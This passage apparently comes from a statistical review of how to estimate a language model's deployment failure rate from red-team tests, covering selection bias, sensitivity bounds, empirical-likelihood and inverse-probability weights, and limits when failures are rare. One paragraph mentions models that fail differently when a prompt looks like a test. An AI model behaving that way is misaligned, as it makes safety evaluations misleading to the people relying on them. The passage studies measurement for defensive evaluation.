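If a red team saves successful attacks and discards the rest, selection depends on whether the model failed, and the resulting error can be large. Suppose testers in the running example recorded every failure but only a tenth of the safe replies. The recorded failure rate would be 9.2% on ordinary prompts instead of 1%, and 71% on attacks instead of 20%. Weights that matched the deployment shares of the two groups would then give an estimate of 9.8%, about eight times θ. If testers kept only failures, any weights that sum to one would give an estimate of 100%.

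If the developer instead keeps prompts that broke an earlier model, they can rerun that model to estimate the selection probability, and the new model's replies don't affect selection. When selection depends on the current model's failures, the remedy is to record every attempt. For their own problem, Pan and Pan similarly advise scoring all the answers whenever possible.

Weights also can't correct for a model that behaves differently when a prompt looks like a test. Let $f_T(x)$ be its chance of failing in the test and $f_D(x)$ its chance in use. Perfect weights then give an estimate that is wrong by

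$$\mathbb{E}_p\big[f_T(x)-f_D(x)\big],$$

and knowing π exactly doesn't reduce this error. If $x$ includes every cue the model can see, the problem is a total lack of overlap, because all the tested prompts contain signs of a test and none of the deployment prompts do. As OpenAI's measurements of test recognition suggest, replaying real conversations removes many of those signs. Reweighting a conventional red-team set leaves them all in place.

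### Sensitivity bounds

A developer who can't rule out hidden selection can still calculate how much it could affect the estimated failure rate. The least demanding approach assumes nothing about the untested prompts. *Finite Population Identification and Design-Based Sensitivity Analysis* (2025) points out that an analyst who sees only $n$ of $N$ outcomes can then bound the population average only by setting the unseen outcomes to their lowest and highest possible values. With 181 failures in 1,000 tests from a log of a million prompts, the failure rate in the log could be anything from 0.02% to 99.9%.

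Limiting how unequal the selection probabilities can be narrows the bounds, though often not by much. Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean*, build on a method by Aronow and Lee that lets the unknown probabilities vary freely between two limits. In the running example, the highest probability is 891 times the lowest, and the resulting range for θ is still 0.02% to 99.5%. Miratrix and colleagues tighten such bounds by assuming that outcomes have a distribution of a certain shape, such as a symmetric one, but this can't help with a binary outcome.

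The bounds become more useful when the analyst starts from estimated weights and asks how wrong they might be. A common model assumes that each prompt's true odds of selection differ from the estimated odds by at most a factor Λ. When selection probabilities are small, this means that each weight could be up to Λ times too small or too large. The highest possible estimate multiplies the weights of all the failures by Λ and divides the weights of all the safe replies by Λ:

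$$\hat\theta_{\max}=\frac{\Lambda^2\hat\theta}{\Lambda^2\hat\theta+1-\hat\theta}.$$

Replacing $\Lambda^2$ with $1/\Lambda^2$ gives the lower limit. These limits are wider than necessary because they don't use what the analyst knows about how common each group is. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (2022) derives sharp bounds, which are the narrowest the assumption allows. In the running example, where nearly all of the log is untested, the sharp bounds are $\hat\theta/\Lambda$ and $\Lambda\hat\theta$ for moderate values of Λ.

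| Λ | Range from the simple formula | Sharp range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.19% | 1.19% |
| 1.5 | 0.53% to 2.64% | 0.79% to 1.79% |
| 2 | 0.30% to 4.60% | 0.60% to 2.38% |
| 3 | 0.13% to 9.78% | 0.40% to 3.57% |

These ranges exclude sampling error, which is large here. If the developer has promised a failure rate below 2%, the promise holds up to a Λ of about 1.7. This threshold is more useful to publish than a range for an arbitrary Λ. Kireyev reports a similar number for each result. In six of the 13 main combinations, a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of refusal to overturn the finding.

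It is hard to decide what value of Λ is plausible. In the example where testers discarded nine-tenths of the safe replies, Λ would have to exceed 8 for the sharp range to include the true θ. Λ also applies only to selection, so if a model recognises tests, the difference between $f_T$ and $f_D$ requires a separate allowance.

If the analyst can name the hidden feature, Λ may be unnecessary. *Sensitivity Analysis for Survey Weights* (2022) considers a feature recorded in the sample but not in the population. Suppose half the red team's ordinary prompts are borderline requests that fail 1.8% of the time, and the other half fail 0.2% of the time. If borderline requests also make up half of ordinary traffic in deployment, θ is 1.19%, but if they make up 5%, it is 0.48%. The analyst has to guess only the feature's overall share of deployment when using moment calibration, but has to guess its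 share among prompts with each combination of the other features when using IPW.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) avoids even that guess. Liu, Wang and Altman object that analysts choose sensitivity factors ad hoc and may get very loose bounds. Their method weights the sample on the features analysts can observe in the target population and assumes the worst case for the rest. In its simplest form, it would treat all ordinary traffic as borderline, giving an upper limit of 1.98% for θ in the example. The limit is valid only if the analyst has identified every feature that affected selection and the test includes every combination of those features that occurs in deployment. If red-teamers chose prompts by intuition, nobody could confirm that the list of features was complete without testing a random sample of deployment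 traffic.

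## Whether stable weights make a reliable estimate

Suppose a developer drew the red-team set from a log and recorded every selection probability correctly. Liu and Fan describe ELW as completely overcoming the instability of inverse-propensity estimators, but an estimate can be stable in several senses. The weights are bounded if no tested prompt can get an unlimited weight. The variance is small if repeating the test with newly selected prompts would give a similar estimate. The intervals are accurate if 95% confidence intervals contain θ in about 95% of such repeats.

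Without further conditions, ELW guarantees only bounded weights. When the average of $1/\pi$ is finite, ELW is at least as precise as either form of IPW in large samples (Theorem 1), but its estimate can still be imprecise.

In the running example, no prompt gets more than 1% of the total ELW weight, but the standard error is still 0.985 percentage points, compared with 0.990 for plain IPW. This is large relative to θ, which is only 1.19%. The standard 95% intervals contain θ only about 63% of the time because, as with plain IPW, they exclude it in the 37% of tests where the ordinary prompts produce no failures. The average of $1/\pi$ is finite here, at about 9,800, but the test has too few ordinary prompts for the large-sample formulas to work.

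Small variance alone isn't enough either. A developer who always reported a failure rate of 1% would have no variance at all.

### A test that misses half of the traffic

One of the earlier examples had a log of 10,000 prompts divided equally between two groups. The rule picks each group A prompt with probability 0.01 and each group B prompt with probability 0.0001. The earlier calculation assumed that exactly one group B prompt entered the test. The most likely outcome is that none does, which has probability

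$$(1-0.0001)^{5{,}000}\approx0.61.$$

The test then contains about 50 prompts, all from group A and all with the same selection probability. ELW gives $\hat\alpha = 0.01$ and weights every prompt by $1/n$, so its estimated failure rate is the share of group A prompts that failed and contains no information about group B.

Suppose the model fails on 2% of group A prompts and 20% of group B prompts, so θ is 11%. If one of the 50 tested prompts fails, ELW gives an estimate of 2%. Liu and Fan's variance formula reduces in this case to $\hat\theta(1-\hat\theta)/n$, the formula for a simple random sample. The resulting 95% interval has an upper limit of 5.9%, about five points below the true rate, even though the weights are equal and the ESS is 50 out of 50.

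Normalised IPW gives the same 2%. Plain IPW gives 1%, because its weights sum to only 0.5. Plain IPW is correct on average because its estimate exceeds 100% in the occasional test that includes a failing group B prompt.

Another 30% of tests contain exactly one group B prompt, which gets an ELW weight of about 0.5. The estimate is then about 1% if the model handles that prompt safely and about 51% if it fails.

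The earlier check on the size of the log detects the problem here, because $n/N$ is 0.005 and $\hat\alpha$ is 0.01. The rule picked about 50 prompts fewer than expected, a shortfall of five standard deviations. However, the check works only when the missing group is large. If the group made up 10% of the log, the test would contain about 90 prompts instead of 100, a shortfall of only one standard deviation. At a failure rate of 20%, that group would still add two percentage points to θ.

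A developer who wrote the selection rule can also apply it to the whole log, which would show that group B makes up half the log. With a 2% failure rate in group A, θ could be anything from 1% to 51%. Narrowing this range requires an assumption about group B. If the developer assumes the two groups' failure rates differ by at most 20 percentage points, the range becomes 1% to 12%.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

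Liu and Fan also tested confidence intervals in the simulations described earlier, where the average of $1/\pi$ was infinite only in the heavy-tailed settings. The standard intervals assume that errors follow a bell curve, while the resampled intervals estimate the shape of the error distribution from the data. The table gives the range across eight settings for each tail. For Ma and Wang's estimator, it uses the tuning that gave the smaller errors.

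| 95% interval | Contained the truth, heavy tail | Contained the truth, light tail |
|---|---|---|
| IPW, standard | 76.1–78.7% | 93.5–95.2% |
| IPW, resampled | 84.5–88.9% | 91.4–94.4% |
| Normalised IPW, standard | 76.2–85.4% | 93.6–94.9% |
| Normalised IPW, resampled | 88.9–91.6% | 92.5–95.1% |
| ELW, standard | 81.6–92.9% | 93.3–94.5% |
| ELW, resampled | 89.3–95.7% | 93.2–94.8% |
| Ma and Wang, resampled | 69.0–94.5% | 88.0–93.4% |

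With light tails, the standard intervals work for all three weighting methods, and ELW has no advantage in coverage. ELW's standard intervals miss the true value too often when the tails are heavy. Coverage was worst in the four noisier settings, which are the better guide to failure rates. In those settings, the intervals missed the true value about 18% of the time instead of 5%, even though every ELW weight was between 0 and 1.

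Resampling raised ELW's coverage in those four settings to between 90.9% and 92.4%, but made the intervals about three times as wide. In the two of these settings where the average outcome was near zero, Ma and Wang's intervals contained the true value 92.9% and 94.5% of the time, more often than ELW's, and were 20% to 25% narrower. Resampling did not fix plain IPW, whose intervals in one setting averaged 6,398 wide for a quantity whose true value was below 1.

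Liu and Fan's resampling works as follows:

1. Draw a small random subset of all $N$ records, tested or not, without replacement. The suggested size is $\sqrt N$, or about 45 records out of 2,000.
2. Compute the ELW estimate and its standard error from the subset.
3. Divide the difference between this estimate and the full-data estimate by the subset's standard error.
4. Repeat 1,000 times, and use the spread of the results to set the width of the interval.

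Liu and Fan introduce this resampling method for cases where the average of $1/\pi$ is infinite, but their proof that it works in large samples assumes the conditions of Theorem 1, which include a finite average. The evidence that it helps under heavy tails therefore comes from the improvement in their simulations.

The suggested subset size, $\sqrt N$, is also too small for red-teaming. In the running example, it is 1,000 records from a log of a million. A subset of that size would contain one tested prompt on average, and 37% of subsets would contain none. Even a subset of 100,000 records would contain about ten tested ordinary prompts, and usually none of them would have produced a failure.

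A developer who makes repeated draws, as Pinterest does, has fewer options. Liu and Fan know of no valid resampling method for that design. In their simulations of this design, ELW's standard intervals contained the true value between 90.6% and 92.3% of the time. Normalised IPW's intervals did better when outcomes were only weakly related to selection, at 93.0% to 94.5%.

Empirical-likelihood ratios are another way to build an interval. Liu and Fan believe that the ratios for ELW follow the usual large-sample distribution, but leave the proof to later work. Karampatziakis and colleagues reported accurate ratio-based intervals, but for a different estimator, which allows for an unobserved record. Without such an allowance, a ratio-based interval computed from a test with only group A prompts would still describe only group A.

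### Estimates from the LaLonde data

Liu and Fan also applied the estimators to a dataset from Robert LaLonde's 1986 study of a US job-training programme. The dataset combines 297 people who took the training with 2,490 others from a national income survey. They estimated the average income that all 2,787 people would have earned in 1978 if they had been trained. To do this, they treated the untrained people's 1978 earnings as missing and used logistic regression to estimate each person's chance of being in the trained group. Many of these probabilities were close to zero, so the data resemble the heavy-tailed simulations.

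The last column of the table shows the estimate after adding 50,000 dollars to everyone's earnings, repeating the analysis, and subtracting 50,000 dollars from the result. A method whose weights sum to one should give the same answer with or without this change.

| Estimator | Estimate (thousands of dollars) | 95% resampled interval | Estimate after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPW | 6.5 | −126.8 to 80.0 | −8.4 |
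| Normalised IPW | 9.2 | −41.6 to 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Ma and Wang, first tuning | 7.2 | −30.4 to 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Ma and Wang, second tuning | 7.0 | −2.7 to 10.4 | 5.6 |
| ELW | 11.1 | −88.6 to 62.7 | 11.1 |

The ELW interval runs from −88,600 to 62,700 dollars. It is about twice as wide as the interval for normalised IPW and almost 12 times as wide as the narrowest interval. More than half of it lies below zero, although average earnings cannot be negative.

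Liu and Fan still prefer the ELW estimate and interval, because ELW performed best overall in the heavy-tailed simulations. Nobody knows the true answer for these data, so this argument can't be checked directly. The narrowest interval, from Ma and Wang's second tuning, may be too narrow, since that method's coverage fell to 69% in one simulation. If the ELW interval is the most trustworthy, the data barely narrow down average earnings after training, even though the bounded weights produced a plausible estimate of 11,100 dollars.

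Liu and Fan used the same data for another test, in which the answer was known. They treated everyone with earnings in 1975 as a complete population and repeatedly sampled about 200 people, with probabilities proportional to those earnings. When they selected each person independently, ELW had the smallest error, 6.14, compared with 8.41 for normalised IPW and 9.35 for plain IPW. When they fixed the sample size, Zong and colleagues' thresholded estimator had a smaller error than ELW, 3.91 compared with 4.66.

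### Limits that apply to every estimator

The wide intervals reflect a limit in the data that no choice of weights can remove, including ELW's. A quantity such as θ is identified if unlimited data would determine it exactly, even if the error shrinks slowly as the data grow. *Irregular Identification, Support Conditions, and Inverse Weight Estimation* (Khan and Tamer, 2010) shows that when identification depends on arbitrarily large weights, the quantity can't be estimated at the regular rate, where quadrupling the data halves the typical error. The actual rate depends on how common tiny selection probabilities are. In such cases, estimates can be numerically unstable or have large standard errors.

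Liu and Fan quote a remark that no estimator can be guaranteed to perform well in this situation. The remark comes from a dispute about simulations. Joseph Kang and Joseph Schafer had constructed an example in which ordinary regression beat every doubly robust estimator they tried. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, repeated the simulation on the same population but hid the outcomes that had been visible and revealed the ones that had been hidden. Regression then did worse than all the doubly robust estimators.

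An analyst with real data can't tell which of these situations applies, because highly variable weights leave too little information. Robins and colleagues conclude that a single estimate is never adequate in such cases. They recommend either making no claim about the population mean or reporting how the estimate changes across several models of selection and of the outcome. A red team following this advice would publish IPW, ELW and outcome-model estimates side by side when the ESS is low, and report any large disagreement among them as a finding.

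Robins and colleagues also make the best case for bounded weights. They show that no unbiased estimator of a yes-or-no average is guaranteed to stay between 0% and 100%. Unbiased estimators in their setting start with a guess $q$ for each unit and correct it by $(y-q)/\pi$ when the outcome is observed. If $\pi$ is 1/17,000 and the guess is 0.5, the correction is 8,500 up or down. In a study of 1,000 people, one such correction would move the estimated average by 8.5, or 850 percentage points. No scientist would publish such a figure on the grounds that it was correct on average, so in their words, "'boundedness' trumps unbiasedness." This is a good reason to prefer ELW or normalised IPW to plain IPW, but an estimated failure rate between 0% and 100% can still be inaccurate.

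*Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how the problem appears in fields from chemistry to reinforcement learning. It distinguishes missing overlap, where the data determine only a range for θ, from thin overlap, where the data eventually determine θ but estimates may converge slowly. In practice, a developer whose test contains no group B prompts is no better off if one could have been picked than if none could.

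Overlap also shrinks as sequences get longer. A sequence's weight is the product of its steps' weights. If the steps are independent and the average squared weight at each one is $c$, the average squared weight for $T$ steps is $c^T$. With $c=1.1$, which corresponds to an ESS of 91% for a single step, 100 steps give an average squared weight of about 13,800. A sample of 13,800 sequences would have an ESS of about one. This affects long agent sessions and any method that reweights a model's replies word by word.

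### Even weights with poor rankings

The clearest example from language models is *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which studies how to compare models using old replies. Landesberg and Narayan took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people chat with anonymous models. They generated replies with a Llama 3.3 70B model and four alternatives: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with new instructions, a larger model, and a version told to be unhelpful. GPT-5 scored every reply, and they treated its scores as the truth.

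Landesberg and Narayan then tried to estimate each alternative's average score from the original model's replies alone. They weighted each reply by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models. These weights were extremely uneven, so they smoothed them by making them rise or fall steadily with the score from a cheaper judge, and blended the results to reduce variance.

| Alternative | ESS before smoothing | ESS after smoothing | Original replies in the alternative's typical range |
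|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, new seed | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| New instructions | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful version | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

For the three alternatives that differed from the original, smoothing raised the effective sample size (ESS) from under 1% to over 80%. But the weighted estimates ranked only 47% of model pairs correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Generating fresh replies from each model and scoring them with the calibrated cheap judge ranked 94% correctly. Adding the weighted data to the fresh replies in a doubly robust estimate did not improve the results.

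The smoothed weights did well on other measures. Excluding the unhelpful version, their typical error was 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as for fresh replies. Their 95% intervals contained the true value 99% of the time. But the intervals were so wide that their combined score for width and accuracy was about ten times worse than for fresh replies. One likely reason for the small errors is that nearly equal weights give nearly the same estimate for every model, the original model's average. That estimate is close to the true value when the models are similar in quality, but it can't show which model is better. ELW gives the same kind of estimate when group B is missing from the test.

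Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower bound on the standard error. Let $R$ be any set of replies, $p_R$ the share of the new model's replies that fall in it, and $q_R$ the share of the old model's. Let $\sigma_R$ be the smallest standard deviation of the outcome for any reply in $R$. Then

$$\text{standard error}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma_R\,p_R}{\sqrt{n\,q_R}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2_R},$$

where $\chi^2_R$ measures how differently the two models distribute their replies within $R$, and is zero if they distribute them identically. The bound follows from counting only the noise in the outcomes. A reply with weight $w$ contributes a variance of at least $w^2\sigma_R^2$, and averaging $w^2$ over the old model's replies in $R$ gives the other terms.

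The same calculation works for prompts. In the running example, let $R$ be ordinary prompts, with $p_R=0.99$, $q_R=0.1$ and $\sigma_R\approx0.0995$. With 1,000 tests, the bound is 0.985 percentage points, which equals the standard error already calculated for ELW. In the example with two equal groups, the expected number of tested group B prompts, $nq_R$, is 0.5. The bound there is 28 percentage points, whereas ELW's formula gave a standard error of 2 points when no group B prompt was tested.

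Smoothing can reduce the variance of the weights below the bound for correct weights, but only by changing the quantity they estimate. The ESS after smoothing is therefore misleading, because it measures how even the new weights are, while the bound depends on how often the old data fall in the region that matters.

As a practical check, Landesberg and Narayan find the range that contains 90% of a new model's typical replies and measure the share of old replies inside it. They advise against weighting if the share is below 70%. The three changed models had shares between 19% and 49%. A low share explains only part of the failure. In the formula, these shares raise the standard error by a factor of only 1.3 to 2.1, while Landesberg and Narayan report total factors of 24 to 61, so the rest has to come from differences between old and new replies within the range.

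Errors in the recorded probabilities also contributed. The same model with a new seed should have had an ESS of 100% before smoothing, but it had 26%. Landesberg and Narayan attribute this gap to inconsistencies in how the software computes probabilities. They can't separate this problem from poor overlap.

The study reweights replies to fixed prompts, while a red-team estimate reweights prompts for a fixed model. A reply is a sequence of hundreds of words, so overlap between two models' replies can be much worse than overlap between prompts grouped into a few topics. The result therefore doesn't show that weighting red-team prompts must fail.

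### A 283-fold error with exact weights

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, the study of insecure code described earlier, took its probabilities directly from the models. In one experiment, the researchers made insecure code more common step by step, drew 1,024 outputs at each step and weighted the failures to match the real model. They compared 35 weighted estimates with failure rates measured by direct sampling.

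At a moderate setting, all 35 estimates were within a factor of three of the direct measurements. One step further, the median error was still a factor of 1.33, but one estimate was 283 times too low. A single piece of code had supplied 99.1% of the corresponding estimate at the previous setting. That code happened not to appear in the new batch, although the batch contained many other failures. Each setting was run once, so the experiment doesn't show how often such errors occur.

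In another test from the same study, on longer pieces of code, one weighted estimate was about 77 times too low. Its bootstrap confidence interval was also far too low, running from 0.8% to 2% of the directly measured rate. The weighted sample contained none of the kinds of failing code that the real model produced, and resampling couldn't add them. When the sample included at least 90% of the real model's failures by type, the weighted estimates were between 0.8 and 1.4 times the direct measurements. But calculating this percentage required measuring the failures directly first.

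This study also reweights outputs rather than prompts. ELW could not have corrected the error because it can only divide the total weight among observations in the sample.

### Evidence from red-team prompts

No published study appears to have used empirical-likelihood weights to estimate a deployment failure rate from red-team prompts. The evidence for these weights consists of Liu and Fan's theorems, their simulations and the job-training data. Most studies of weighting in language models concern replies, whose probabilities the models supply.

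The closest direct evidence comes from a study that goes in the opposite direction, from ordinary conversations to red-team prompts. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) develops upper bounds on a chatbot's risk that hold with high probability. In one experiment, the aim was to bound the toxicity of replies to red-team prompts, using 40,000 ordinary conversations with toxicity scores and 38,961 unscored prompts from Anthropic's red-team dataset.

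A bound that ignored the difference between the two sets was 0.00078, slightly below the measured risk of 0.00083. A bound corrected for the difference was 0.01541, which is valid but almost 19 times the measured risk. A developer estimating θ would face the reverse problem, with many scored attacks and few scored ordinary prompts, so the gap may be a different size in that case.

Other work on deployment risk does not weight prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) samples many replies to each query to estimate the query's chance of producing a given behaviour. It then extrapolates how the largest of these chances grow with the number of queries. Kaur cites a study by Chouldechova and colleagues, which concludes that the conditions needed for attack success rates to support comparisons between systems rarely hold.

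A developer with a traffic log could test ELW directly. It could run a model on 100,000 randomly chosen prompts from the log and grade the replies, which would measure a failure rate near 1% to within about 0.07 percentage points. It could then draw thousands of artificial red-team sets from those graded prompts under known selection rules, without running the model again, and count how often each method's interval contained the measured rate. The results would apply only to red-team sets drawn from logs. Testing the weights on red-team prompts that people write would require comparing estimates from real red-team sets with failure rates measured in deployment.

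## Whether weighting works when failures are rare

A well-trained model may fail on only one ordinary prompt in a thousand. The weighted estimate then depends on a few failures, or none, even if the developer knows every selection probability and has tested every kind of prompt.

### How much precision ELW adds

Liu and Fan's variance formulas (Theorem 1) become simpler when the outcome is a yes-or-no failure. Let $F$ be the average of $1/\pi$ among the prompts on which the model fails, and $M$ its average over all prompts. Then $B_{yy}$ and $B_{y1}$ both equal $\theta F$, and $B_{11}$ equals $M$, so

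$$\Sigma_{\text{IPW}}=\theta(F-\theta),\qquad \Sigma_{\text{IPW}}-\Sigma_{\text{ELW}}=\frac{\theta^2(F-1)^2}{M-1}.$$

Dividing the second expression by the first gives the share of the variance that ELW removes:

$$\frac{\theta(F-1)^2}{(M-1)(F-\theta)}.$$

If θ is 0.1% and $F$ and $M$ are both 100, ELW reduces the variance by about 0.1% and the standard error by about 0.05%.

When $F$ and $M$ are large, the formula is close to $\theta F/M$. This ratio is the failing prompts' share of the sum of $1/\pi$ over every prompt in the log. In the running example it is 1%, which is why ELW lowered the standard error only from 0.990 to 0.985 percentage points.

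The table gives three cases, all with θ at 0.1%.

| Which prompts the rule tends to pick | $F$ | $M$ | Change in variance with ELW | Change in variance with normalised IPW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failing and safe prompts equally | 100 | 100 | −0.1% | −0.1% |
| Mostly failing prompts | 10 | 1,000 | −0.001% | +9.8% |
| Mostly safe prompts | 10,000 | 20 | −53% | −0.2% |

A successful red team produces the middle case, where normalising the weights makes the estimate less precise. ELW avoids that loss of precision, but so does plain IPW.

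ELW has a large advantage only in the last case, where failing prompts account for half of the total inverse probability because the selection rule almost never picks them. A log of a million prompts would contain 1,000 failing ones, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection, so about nine tests in ten would include none of them. The large-sample formula would describe the estimate well only if the log were hundreds of times bigger.

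The same formula explains why ELW's gains looked so large in some of Liu and Fan's simulations. If a developer estimates the share of safe replies, θ becomes 99.9%, and when $F$ and $M$ are both 100, ELW removes 99.9% of plain IPW's variance. But the developer could get nearly all of that precision by estimating the failure rate with plain IPW and subtracting the result from 100%.

### One failure on an ordinary prompt

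Suppose a log of 10,000 prompts contains 9,900 ordinary prompts and 100 risky ones. The rule picks each ordinary prompt with probability 0.002 and each risky prompt with probability 0.8. The resulting test has 20 ordinary prompts, one of which fails, and 80 risky prompts, 24 of which fail.

Each ordinary prompt represents $1/0.002=500$ prompts in the log, and each risky prompt represents 1.25. The IPW estimate is

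$$\frac{1\times500+24\times1.25}{10{,}000}=\frac{530}{10{,}000}=5.3\%.$$

The one failure on an ordinary prompt accounts for 500 of the 530. The weights sum to 10,100, so normalised IPW gives 530/10,100, or 5.25%. For ELW, the constant $\delta$ that makes the weights sum to one is about 0.00002. Each ordinary prompt gets a weight of 0.0495 and each risky prompt 0.000125, which again gives 5.25%.

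If the ordinary prompt had not failed, all three methods would have given 0.3%.

| | One ordinary failure | No ordinary failures |
|---|---|---|
| IPW | 5.30% | 0.30% |
| Normalised IPW | 5.25% | 0.30% |
| ELW | 5.25% | 0.30% |
| Standard 95% interval for ELW | −4.2% to 14.7% | 0.18% to 0.42% |
| Range from an exact 95% interval for ordinary prompts | 0.4% to 24.9% | 0.3% to 17.0% |

The last row is an exact binomial interval from the 20 ordinary prompts, multiplied by ordinary prompts' 99% share of the log, plus 0.3 points for the risky prompts. It does not include the small uncertainty about the risky group.

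The standard interval is most misleading when no sampled ordinary prompt fails, as in the running example. The interval there is only 0.24 points wide, but a model that fails on 5% of ordinary prompts would have a 36% chance of no failures on 20 of them.

The estimate can also be correct on average without ever being close to the true value. If the model fails on 1% of ordinary prompts, θ is about 1.3%. With 20 ordinary prompts in the test, the model usually fails on none of them, which gives an estimate of about 0.3%. Sometimes it fails on one, which gives about 5.3%, and occasionally it fails on more, which gives a higher estimate.

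### When the test finds no failures

A weighted estimate adds up the weights of the failures, so if the test finds no failures, IPW, normalised IPW, ELW and moment calibration all give exactly zero. The usual variance formulas also give zero. Resampling can't help, because every resample of a dataset without failures also has no failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, criticise this behaviour in ordinary language-model benchmarks, where the standard interval shrinks to a point when a model gets every question right or every question wrong. The interval is also unreliable in less extreme cases. In their simulations with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval needlessly wide in practice,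 but the extra width is less of a drawback when a developer is claiming that a model is safe.

To get an exact upper limit after $n$ tests without a failure, find the failure rate $p$ that would produce such a clean result 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation $3/n$ is called the rule of three. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small clinical trials, recommends a formula that also works at other confidence levels. Replacing 0.05 with 0.01 gives a 99% limit of about $4.6/n$.

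In a weighted test, it is hard to decide what $n$ should be. Suppose the model in the running example had passed all 1,000 tests. Using $n=1{,}000$ would give a limit of 0.3%, but 900 of those prompts were attacks, which make up only 1% of deployment. The other 100 tests cover the remaining 99%. They give a limit of 2.95% for ordinary prompts, which leads to a limit of 2.9% for θ.

This reasoning extends to any number of groups. Let group $g$ make up a share $s_g$ of deployment, and suppose the test includes $n_g$ randomly chosen prompts from it. Failure rates $p_g$ are compatible with a clean result, at the 95% level, if they would produce one at least 5% of the time. This requires $\sum_g n_g p_g$ to be at most about 3, so

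$$\theta=\sum_g s_g p_g=\sum_g \frac{s_g}{n_g}\,n_g p_g\ \le\ 3\,\max_g\frac{s_g}{n_g}.$$

The correct weight for each tested prompt in group $g$ is $s_g/n_g$. If the test finds no failures, the upper limit for θ is about three times the largest weight. With equal weights of $1/n$, this is the rule of three. If the test omits a group entirely, that group has no finite weight, and θ could be at least as high as the group's share of traffic.

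The effective sample size (ESS) can give an upper limit on the failure rate that is too low. Suppose one tested prompt represents 5% of traffic and 999 prompts share the other 95%. The ESS is 294, which gives a limit of about 1%. But the group with one tested prompt could fail 95% of the time and still pass its single test one time in 20, so the limit should be about 4.8%.

Karampatziakis and colleagues' empirical-likelihood intervals don't shrink to zero width when a test finds no failures, because they allow for a failure that did not occur in the test. The table compares this method with others on the running example when no failures are found.

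| Method | Upper limit for θ |
|---|---|
| Standard interval | 0% |
| Exact binomial, counting all 1,000 prompts as deployment traffic | 0.3% |
| Empirical likelihood | 1.9% |
| Exact binomial on the 100 ordinary prompts | 2.9% |
| Binomial scaled by the largest weight | 3.0% |

The empirical-likelihood limit is far better than zero but still too low for a 95% claim, because if the ordinary failure rate were just above the limit, about 15% of tests would find no failures. Karampatziakis and colleagues reported good coverage on average over 40 datasets, which doesn't guarantee good coverage when failures are this rare. The last method in the table is the binomial interval they used for comparison, which treats every observation as if it could have the largest possible weight. It was usually much too wide in their trials, but when a test finds no failures, it nearly matches the exact calculation.

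All these limits assume that the ordinary prompts are a random sample of ordinary traffic and that their results are independent. But testers often write several versions of one request. Kaur uses the standard survey correction, which divides the sample size by $1+(k-1)\rho$, where $k$ is the number of prompts in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between their results. If the 100 ordinary prompts were ten versions each of ten requests, with a correlation of 0.1, they would be equivalent to about 53 independent prompts, and their limit would rise from 2.95% to about 5.5%. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and prefers a statistical model of the clusters. Bowyer and colleagues found that with few questions, even standard intervals corrected for clustering contained the true value too rarely.

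### What a clean benchmark can establish

A developer may want to know how strongly a clean result supports the claim that a model is safe, as well as what it rules out. Kaur answers this by comparing two hypotheses. Under one, the harm rate is $p$. Under the other, it is half of $p$. A clean result on $n$ independent prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-p/2}\right)^n\approx e^{-np/2}.$$

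With 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, and $p$ at 0.1%, this factor is 0.77. Someone who began with even odds would still assign 44% probability to the higher rate. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would produce a clean result on AdvBench 59% of the time.

Kaur calculates how many clean tests are needed for several claims:

| Claim | $p=1\%$ | $p=0.1\%$ | $p=0.01\%$ | $p=0.001\%$ |
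|---|---|---|---|---|
| The odds of the higher rate fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| A model with rate $p$ would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds of the higher rate fall tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |

Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing benchmarks altogether. AdvBench is large enough to support all three claims when the harm rate is 1%. But a developer who can test at most 100,000 prompts cannot halve the odds with a clean result once the harm rate falls below about 1 in 70,000. Kaur thinks developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

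A single observed failure can favour either the higher or the lower rate, depending on $p$. With 520 prompts and $p$ at 1%, the higher rate would produce about five failures, so finding only one favours the lower rate. With $p$ at 0.01%, finding one failure favours the higher rate and is about 26 times as informative as finding none.

These calculations concern the harm rate on the benchmark's own prompts. To apply them to ordinary traffic, a developer should count only the ordinary prompts. If one in ten red-team prompts were ordinary, the set would need about 30,000 prompts to provide the 2,995 clean tests in the table.

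Kaur also extends the calculation to adaptive attacks, where a tester bases each prompt on the replies to earlier ones. The whole campaign then counts as one trial, however many prompts it includes. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. A single failed campaign then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Red-teaming can therefore provide strong evidence about whether a weakness exists but little about θ. To measure the 90%, testers need to run the same campaign on a model known to have the weakness, and Kaur writes that laboratories almost never report the result.

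### Testing each prompt many times

Another way to look for rare failures is to get many replies to each prompt. Whether this improves the estimate of θ depends on how failures are distributed among prompts. If a developer averages $k$ replies to each of $n_O$ random ordinary prompts, the variance of the estimated ordinary failure rate is

$$\frac{1}{n_O}\left(\operatorname{Var}[f(x)]+\frac{\mathbb{E}[f(x)\{1-f(x)\}]}{k}\right).$$

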